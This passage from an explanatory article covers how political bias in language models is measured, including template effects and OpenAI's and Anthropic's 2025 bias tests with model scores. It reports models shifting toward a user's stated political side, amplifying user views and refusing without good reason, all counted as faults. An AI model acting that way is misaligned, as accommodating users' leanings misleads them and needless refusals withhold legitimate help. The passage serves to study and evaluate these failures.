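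These two topics account for 85% of the total difference. On the other four, the methods differed by less than 0.1 points on average, so templates do not distort every topic. The experiment does not show which set gives the correct leaning, because there were too few real prompts to calculate a reliable score for comparison, and Claude's idea of a neutral question may itself be slanted. There is stronger evidence that a researcher can change a model's apparent leaning on some topics with a few words that seem neutral.

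The grade also depends on the type of request. When a user asks for a one-sided speech and the model writes one, the grade mostly shows that the model followed instructions. When users asked for information or an opinion, GPT-5.4 mini moved towards their side less often, and usually only if it already favoured that side. For example, it moved towards users who supported Ukraine but not towards those who supported Russia.

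### What the developers measure

AI companies have their own reasons to measure political bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting Claude's neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2025 check whether a model treats users and viewpoints fairly, not which party it is closest to.

OpenAI objects in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow part of everyday use. Its own test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic covered from five positions ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing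 without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Emotional liberal prompts affected the models more than emotional conservative ones did. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The rate among political replies could be much higher, because most people ask about other things. If one reply in a thousand were political, up to 10% of the political replies could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

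OpenAI's test and a VAA can easily give different results for the same model. A VAA requires the model to take a position on a proposal, such as "agree" on a rent cap, but OpenAI's rules count it as a fault if the model states that opinion as its own. A model could therefore improve on OpenAI's test by no longer stating opinions as its own, while its forced answers to the Wahl-O-Mat stayed the same.

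Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair consists of similar requests from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and a request for one supporting Republican health policy. A model does well if the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The pairs are good for detecting unequal help, but a model with a high score may still give a one-sided answer to a user who takes no side.

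The comparison between companies is not entirely even, because Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell it to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic warns that such instructions can appreciably affect the results. It also trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, which is close to what the test rewards. The test mainly covers American politics and grades only one reply at a time.

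Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% between human graders in a similar exercise. The models could agree and still be wrong, since they may share blind spots. They also applied different ideas of fairness to the same instructions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between them concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply only said that the issue was complicated, whereas Claude marked it down for not doing what the user had asked.

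Similar problems affect the academic tests. Chalkidis found that the three graders agreed least about Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese model DeepSeek differed most from the others. An average of zero in these tests is as ambiguous as a score near the centre of the Political Compass.

Companies could instead ask users to judge the replies. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and users trusted those replies more. Relying on user ratings takes the decision away from the developer's own model, but the result then depends on which users rate the replies and what they consider neutral.
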